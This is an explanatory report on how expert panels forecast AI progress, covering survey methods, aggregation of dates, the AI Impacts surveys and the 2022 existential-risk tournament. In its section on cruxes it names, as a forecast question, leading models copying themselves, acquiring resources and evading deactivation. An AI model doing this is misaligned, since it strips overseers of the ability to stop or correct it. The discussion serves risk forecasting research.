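# What expert panels expect from AI over the next decades, and how their forecasts are made

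## What experts are asked about future AI, and how

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are judgements by groups of specialists about when AI systems will reach given abilities and how they will affect work, science and security. Such forecasts date back to at least 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists this poll among the forerunners of its own survey.

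Governments have a practical reason to want such forecasts, because planning a power grid, a school system or an army for the 2030s means assuming something about AI systems that nobody has yet built. They can measure what present models do, but no data show when a later model will be able to do an accountant's whole job, and they have to plan before that is known. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and grave contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

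Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their judgement in a structured way when data cannot settle a question. Their answers are often probabilities or dates. Other fields have used the method for longer. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the few options left when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats expert judgements as an addition to other evidence, and in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* warns against using them as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

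### Milestones

Most AI forecasts concern a milestone, meaning a described ability or effect whose arrival people can in principle recognise and date. The OECD, an organisation of 38 member countries, has an Expert Group on AI Futures whose mandate includes identifying key milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, gives three requirements for a milestone: it should matter, respondents should understand it easily, and someone should plausibly be able to tell whether it has happened in the real world. The first and third are hard to meet together because the events that are easiest to check tend to be the least important.

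Forecasts about test scores and single tasks are the easiest to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 39 tasks, including folding laundry and coding a complete payment processing site. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any chose to.

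A general level of ability is much harder to define. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but each exercise words it differently. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues used the same term for a stricter standard, that unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable, but they are easy to confuse because the term is the same. Even Sarma and colleagues, who devote a chapter to definitions, at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to figures from the survey by Grace and colleagues.

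The strictest recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

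Milestones can also describe an effect on society. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked what share of working hours in the United States generative AI would assist by 2030. The median expert answered 18%. A labour ministry would be more interested in this share than in a test score, but the share needs to be measured well. The panel's organisers showed respondents a starting value of 2%; a newer version of the study behind that value put it between 1.6% and 6.6%.

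An AI capability can exist long before it has large effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when productivity, labour markets or security measurably change. In American manufacturing, sector-wide gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity's lag is a poor guide to AI's. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts differed over economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because of disagreement about how soon it would come.

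In these exercises, the medium term means about 2030 to 2035, which is soon enough for a government to hold the forecasters to account. The long term runs from 2040 to 2100. Nobody can score long-term forecasts for many years, which is one reason LEAP also includes questions that resolve within months or a few years.

### Five ways of asking

In a one-off survey, researchers send a questionnaire once to a defined group. Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The method is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but it records opinions at only one point in time, and those who reply may differ from those who do not.

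A repeated panel surveys the same people each time, so a change in the average reflects changes in their views rather than in who was asked. LEAP, which began in June 2025, sends its members five or six questions roughly every month. It has had trouble keeping them, with 23% fewer experts completing the second round than the first.

In forecasting tournaments, participants give numerical forecasts, and the organisers reward accuracy where events allow them to judge it. Participants often also write down their reasons and try to persuade one another. The main example on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and skilled generalist forecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

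A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes it as one of the oldest formal methods for gathering expert judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the method to survey 272 experts on the dangers of AI.

In a scenario exercise, participants work through descriptions of several possible futures and consider what they would do in each. Scenario exercises are part of strategic foresight, the methods governments use to prepare for different futures without predicting one. RAND ran such exercises in 2024, and participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

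Surveys, panels and tournaments normally produce probabilities, or dates with probabilities attached. Delphi studies can too, though many of their organisers ask for ratings or rankings instead. Scenario exercises usually produce no probabilities, and a vivid scenario is not necessarily a likely one. The LEAP organisers, however, also describe scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and ask their panel how probable each is.

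### What a date with a probability means

Few forecasters can name with confidence the year in which AI will match human workers, so researchers ask for several years, each with a probability. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

A forecaster whose 10% year is 2022 sees a 90% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by then, so its absence in 2022 does not refute the forecast. At the 50% year, the forecaster considers it equally likely that the milestone has or has not arrived. Headlines tend to quote this year, usually without the other two. The 90% year still leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes later or never. The gap between the 10% and 90% years shows how unsure the forecaster is, and here it was 53 years.

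Researchers can also fix the years and ask for the probability at each. The two versions of the question should produce consistent answers but do not. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. For quantities, researchers ask for percentiles. On working hours, the median expert in LEAP gave 9% as the 25th percentile and 28% as the 75th, which means a one-in-four chance of a figure below 9% and a one-in-four chance of a figure above 28%.

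Some questions ask when an event will happen, assuming that it does. In the spring of 2026 the LEAP organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and then, supposing that it happened, when. The median answers were an 80% probability overall, and 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the years by which the conditional chance reached 25%, 50% and 75%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40%, which is half of 80%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), around 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the last two dates. This calculation is rough, because the medians may come from different people, but a gap of about seven years is too large to ignore.

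### Turning many answers into one

Suppose that five experts each name the year by which they see a 50% chance of some milestone. The answers below are invented.

| Expert | Year for a 50% chance | Weight from past performance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 0.5 |
| B | 2034 | 0.5 |
| C | 2040 | 0 |
| D | 2060 | 0 |
| E | 2136 | 0 |

The group's forecast depends on how the five answers are combined. The median, the middle answer when all are in order, is 2040. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 2060. If the organisers had first tested all five experts on questions with known answers, and only A and B had done well, the performance-weighted average would be 2032, 28 years earlier than the mean.

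The mean is so late because of E's answer. If E had said 2636, the mean would have moved a century later, to 2160, and the median would have stayed the same. Dates are skewed this way because respondents can't name a year in the past but can name one arbitrarily far in the future. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and their median 50% date was 2040, while the mean was 2081.

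An answer of "never" is a further difficulty because it can't be averaged with a year. If E says "never" and the organisers drop the answer, the mean falls to 2041, the average of the other four, so the most sceptical member makes the group look more optimistic. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages. This matters little for their 50% date, where seven people answered "never", but it matters more for their 90% date, where 28 people (16.5%) did.

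Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, citing research that found the simple median does well across many settings. For the probabilities of their three scenarios, they use the mean, because each person's figures add up to 100% and so do their means, while the medians might not. A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. For example, the median answer was 18% of working hours, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.

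Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the averaged curve reached 50%. For their version of HLMI that year was 2047, which is neither the median nor the mean of the respondents' dates.

Experts' forecasts can be combined with equal weights, or weighted by how experts rate their own knowledge or how well they perform on test questions. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) objects to equal weights because they treat all experts as equally knowledgeable, and to self-rated weights because confidence is a poor measure of knowledge and women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men do. The case for weighting by performance rests largely on *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), which gathered 49 studies,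 on matters such as volcanoes, ice sheets and airport safety, in which 516 experts had also answered test questions from their own field. Only 133 of them passed a conventional statistical check on whether the truth fell inside their stated ranges as often as it should, so the zeros in the table above are plausible.

Cooke and colleagues then used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, on a score that multiplies accuracy by how informative the stated ranges were. It did better because its ranges were more informative, although equal weighting was slightly more accurate.

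None of the 49 studies concerned AI, and applying the method to AI is not straightforward. An organiser can test people on next year's benchmark scores, but it is not yet known whether those who predict them well also have good judgement about 2050. The LEAP organisers intend to study this.

### Who answers

Most respondents in these exercises come from six communities. Academic AI researchers are the most frequent respondents, usually because organisers can find them through their published papers; Grace and colleagues recruited all 2,778 of their respondents from six leading publication venues. Staff of AI companies see unreleased systems and also have a stake in the outcome. Economists study how technology affects output and jobs, and policy professionals work in think tanks, advocacy groups and government. By November 2025, LEAP had responses from 76 computer scientists, 76 people in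 the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and from about 1,400 members of the American public for comparison.

It had also recruited 60 superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record rather than for knowledge of AI. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Both records are mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill necessarily extends to unprecedented events decades away.

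Staff at AI companies are hard to recruit. People at the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those the LEAP organisers first set out to reach, but 8% of those who took part in the first round. The organisers correct for this by giving lab staff's answers extra weight. Of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 102 said they worked for a university and nine for a frontier AI company.

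## Surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest series of forecasts by AI researchers. The research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led it each time. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so the rounds can show how expectations have changed, although a different set of people answers each time.

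A few years before the first AI Impacts round, Müller and Bostrom had obtained a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of reaching an easier milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a separate survey of machine learning researchers that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds.

### Who gets which question

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, raising the number of invitations to around 20,000. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method, that the team writes individually to every author whose address it can find, pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

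The respondents have first-hand knowledge of AI research, though many are fairly new to it. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Grace and colleagues note that these experts in AI research may lack skill in forecasting.

To fit in more questions, the team sends most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023 each person forecast dates for four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) got 1,714 answers, and the one on the survey's other general milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), got 774. Because respondents are assigned at random, the groups are alike, so when two similar questions get very different answers, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions.

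The two general milestones have similar definitions. FAOL arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and HLMI arrives when they can do every task better and more cheaply. For both, respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Respondents answer the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, but the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) has no such assumption. Before estimating when FAOL will arrive, respondents estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, and they name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated.

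### From three answers to one date

Respondents who estimate when a milestone will be reached give three answers, in the same format throughout the survey. Half give the number of years until the chance of reaching it is 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half give the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 (the fixed-years format).

The analysts then fit a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero today, rises, and flattens out as it approaches 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one that stretches it along the time axis and one that changes its shape. Because every such curve approaches 100%, it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come.

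In an invented example of the fixed-probabilities format, respondent A answers 3, 10 and 23 years, B answers 6, 20 and 46, and C answers 25, 80 and 185. Curves fitted to these answers give the following chances that the milestone has been reached.

| Years from now | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 2% | 24% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 7% | 47% |
| 22 | 88% | 55% | 8% | 50% |
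| 40 | 99% | 85% | 21% | 68% |
| 80 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 22 years, which is the group's date. The median of the three 50% answers is 20 years, and their mean is about 37. If C's answers were ten times as long, with 800 years for the 50% chance, the mean would jump to 277 years. The averaged curve would reach 50% only about two years later, because C contributes very little to the average at that point in either case. Late answers matter much more when they are common. If B agreed with C, the group's date would move from 22 years to about 46, although nobody in the group had given that date.

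In the fixed-years format, B should answer 21% at 10 years, 50% at 20 and 92% at 50, which would give the same fitted curve. Real respondents are less consistent. In 2023, people who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while those who filled in probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and weight them equally, so the published date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups that differed only in how their question was laid out.

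The early end of an averaged curve can differ widely from the median respondent's forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 saw a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) after 50 years, in 2066. The averaged curve from the same round reached 10% before 2037. Both figures can be right, because if one respondent in ten is sure that a milestone will come early, the average reaches 10% early whatever the other nine think. The 2023 forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 also depends heavily on the respondents with the shortest timelines.

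### The dates from 2016 to 2024

The most recent responses date from December 2024. AI Impacts published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the main figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 for the analysis. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had more respondents, although it calls this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

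| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts first published 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) described the expected wait for HLMI as about eight years shorter than in 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date had hardly changed, moving only about two years earlier.

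In the 2023 survey, the forecast date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys, and governments had begun to discuss regulating AI. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The question format does not explain the change either, because even the fixed-years format, which produces the later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the two formats combined had given in 2022. By December 2024, the forecast date had moved another five years earlier.

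Those answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. If opinion kept moving in the same direction, researchers asked in September 2026 would have given a date earlier than 2042, but the series has no newer survey to confirm this.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. This may mean that the new chatbots changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their view of particular problems. But most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their forecasts could not have moved 13 years earlier.

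In 2023, six tasks had 50% dates more than ten years away:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicating a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
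| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

The forecast in the last row is 2050, although AI did this in 2026. That forecast is also three years later than the same survey's date for HLMI, when machines were expected to have an even chance of beating people at every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could be better than any mathematician and still need years to solve such a problem. But they suggest that many respondents did not consider the hardest tasks one by one when they dated HLMI.

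Individual answers vary so widely that, as AI Impacts acknowledges, most experts must be fairly inaccurate on many of these questions, even if the average is accurate. The larger 2023 sample made the average more precise but did not bring opinions closer together. Few researchers seem to see themselves as outliers. Of 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot".

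The surveys also ask about the consequences of AI. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current one. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of this question, and Grace accepts that the answers do not show how much of the risk respondents attribute to literal extinction.

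### Why full automation of labor comes decades later

In every round, respondents have put full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 50% date for FAOL was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024, which is 104, 69 and 56 years after the corresponding dates for HLMI. By the definitions, though, FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or slightly before it. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that are better than people at every task should be able to do every job. The FAOL definition is also a little more lenient, because it only requires that such machines "could be built".

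Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons but say they do not know which is right. According to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear to the survey team in 2026. The published figures allow a rough test of some of these explanations.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts looks especially large because it is measured in years. In the 2023 results, the chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. The same rise for FAOL takes 79 years, from 2037 to 2116, or about half a point a year. On a curve that flat, a modest difference in probability becomes a difference of decades. In 2047, when the chance of HLMI is 50%, a straight line between the two FAOL dates gives a chance of about 15%, and the true curve is probably somewhat higher. A gap of roughly 30 percentage points therefore remains to be explained.

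One possible explanation for the difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. On this assumption, the chance of HLMI by 2037 is about 30% (again on a straight line), while the chance of FAOL by then is 10%. If the assumption fully explained the difference, respondents would have to think it at least two-thirds likely that some disaster would seriously disrupt science by 2037. That is hard to believe, given that 68% of the group thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

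Respondents may also have had physical work in mind when they thought about occupations and mainly intellectual work when they thought about tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. In 2023 their date for wiring a new house was only 17 years away, far earlier than the 2116 date for occupations. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, so physical skill may explain some of the late dates, but construction and repair work was not among the top five categories.

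More plausibly, some respondents estimated when AI would be adopted, although they were told to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody needs to work. The wording of the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) encourages this reading, because respondents were asked for the chance that full automation of labor "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. Someone who expects unions, licensing rules or customers' habits to protect certain jobs for generations could easily give a date in the next century. Respondents could also comment on how they interpreted the questions, and those comments could show how common this misreading is.

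The order of the questions probably matters as well. Respondents asked about FAOL have just been thinking about which occupation would be automated last, and FAOL requires automating that one too. Respondents asked about HLMI get no such prompt, so they may picture a very capable general system without searching for the one task it would still fail at. That would also explain why their date for HLMI is earlier than the date for solving a famous mathematical problem. If so, part of the error is that the HLMI date is too early for HLMI as defined.

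Adoption and question order look like the best explanations for the gap between forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), but nobody can yet say how many years of the gap each accounts for. AI Impacts could test this with little extra effort, since it already assigns questions at random. It could ask some respondents to name the hardest task before they estimate when HLMI will arrive, and ask others to estimate a date for FAOL without the preceding questions about jobs.

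News coverage and AI Impacts both usually lead with HLMI. Grace admitted in 2022 that her headline forecast was biased because it left out the FAOL answers. A government that plans around the HLMI date of 2042 is therefore using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question; the FAOL date is 2098. The direction of change is better supported than either date, because both milestones moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The FAOL shift between 2022 and 2023 was also statistically significant among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, the group for which Grace and colleagues tested it.

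### Who did not answer

About 85% of invited researchers did not take part in 2023, and about 90% did not in 2024. If people with strong expectations about AI are more likely to reply, the averages will be wrong, and a large sample does not correct this. Suppose 60% of respondents expected HLMI before 2050 but only 40% of the others did. With a response rate of 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 42%.

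In the *FAQ*, Grace argues that the response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, from which she expected only about 10% for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited similarly got 4%. A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so her checks on who took part are more important.

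In the 2023 survey, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the final page. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Any serious bias must therefore come from the much larger number who never opened the survey.

The invitation did not mention risk, so recipients knew little about the survey's content. Some might have recognised the organisers, who have ties to the AI safety community, a network of people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the invitations, which made no systematic difference to the response rate. She calls this an informal test because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies.

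Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from a question about respondents' prior interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same 5% median chance of extinction or disempowerment as the whole group, so an influx of worried researchers cannot explain that figure. But Grace does not report the same comparison for the predicted date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and enthusiasts for fast progress might be overrepresented without affecting the median answer on extinction.

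The most useful check for response bias in the forecast dates compares respondents by where they studied. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Even if half of all respondents had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast only about a year earlier. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. These biases are small, but demographic checks cannot detect differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same background.

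Grace's checks mostly use the 2023 survey, and the response rate has since fallen by about a third. In 2024 the team gave a link to people who declined the survey so they could explain why. Only 12 did, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. As a stronger test, Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to see how the results change.

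Higher payments would not bring in researchers whom AI Impacts never invited. Frontier AI companies have published less and less at the six venues used to select invitees, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks these companies' staff are probably underrepresented. Including more of them would probably have made the forecast dates earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

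The size of the effect depends on how much weight company staff should get. Suppose they made up a tenth of the sample and gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2042, while everyone else gave it 50%. The average would rise by three percentage points. If the group's forecast probability climbs two points a year, its date for HLMI would be about a year and a half earlier. The shift would be much larger only if staff answers counted for more than other people's, on the grounds that staff have seen systems that academics have not.

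## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the attempt to resolve its disagreements

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answer alone, without having to defend their answers or listen to other views. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. On AI, the two groups ended about as far apart as they began. In 2023 the institute brought 22 people together for two months to find out why.

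### How the tournament worked

Forecasting tournaments normally depend on events soon showing who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this format is poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few near-term events help predict the long-run outcome. Forecasters also couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be alive.

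The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked through 59 questions. Each participant first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and specialists into separate online groups. Next they merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for a second round of debate. Everyone then submitted individual forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

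According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a motive to share good arguments. Participants also estimated what others would forecast, and the organisers could check these estimates without waiting until 2100.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the tournament's median forecasts for one AI milestone and two outcomes. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

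| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters and AI experts differed by only five years on when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which it did in 2025, earlier than both groups predicted. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

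Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

When the institute published these results in July 2023, some readers blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

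By then the institute had already tested such objections in a follow-up project, an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject and were expected by the institute to put the chance above 10%. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

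Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between them does not show how divided experts are in general. The labels are also rough, since several sceptics considered themselves worried about AI and one called a 1% risk high.

All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

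The sceptics began by reading essays that make the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions they might disagree on. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

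The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the growing response to AI from governments and the public after GPT-4's release, and only one credited the project's discussions.

Some members of the two groups were much closer together than the group medians were. The least worried member of the concerned group finished at 2.4%, and the most worried sceptic at 2%.

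### How to weigh a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer should change someone's mind about a larger question, in this case whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Each crux had to be answerable by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on a few of the most promising topics.

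For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers then calculated what each person's forecast of catastrophe should be if the answer was no. For example, a person might see a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If a "yes" would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28%, a "no" must lower it to about 15.7%, because the two forecasts, weighted by the chances of "yes" and "no", have to average 20%.

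The weight of a crux for one person is the size of the change its answer would cause in their forecast, averaged over yes and no. The researchers measure a change from an old forecast *p* to a new one *q* as *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which gives changes among very small probabilities more weight than counting percentage points would. They then compare the average with the score of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. The example above scores about 2% of that maximum.

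A second measure shows whether an answer would bring two people closer together. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

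| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two possible gaps, the researchers combine Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% into a single chance of 22.2%. They convert both to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their logarithmic scale, the gap shrinks by 5.35%, which they translate into 1.2 points.

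If testers find these abilities, the gap grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Yael's possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each one is, must average today's 22.9%, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability of the finding. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. Measured in percentage points, a question that both people considered equally likely to resolve "yes" could not be expected to bring a pair like this closer.

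### How much the best questions would settle

The METR question was the most useful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but its answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the typical pair.

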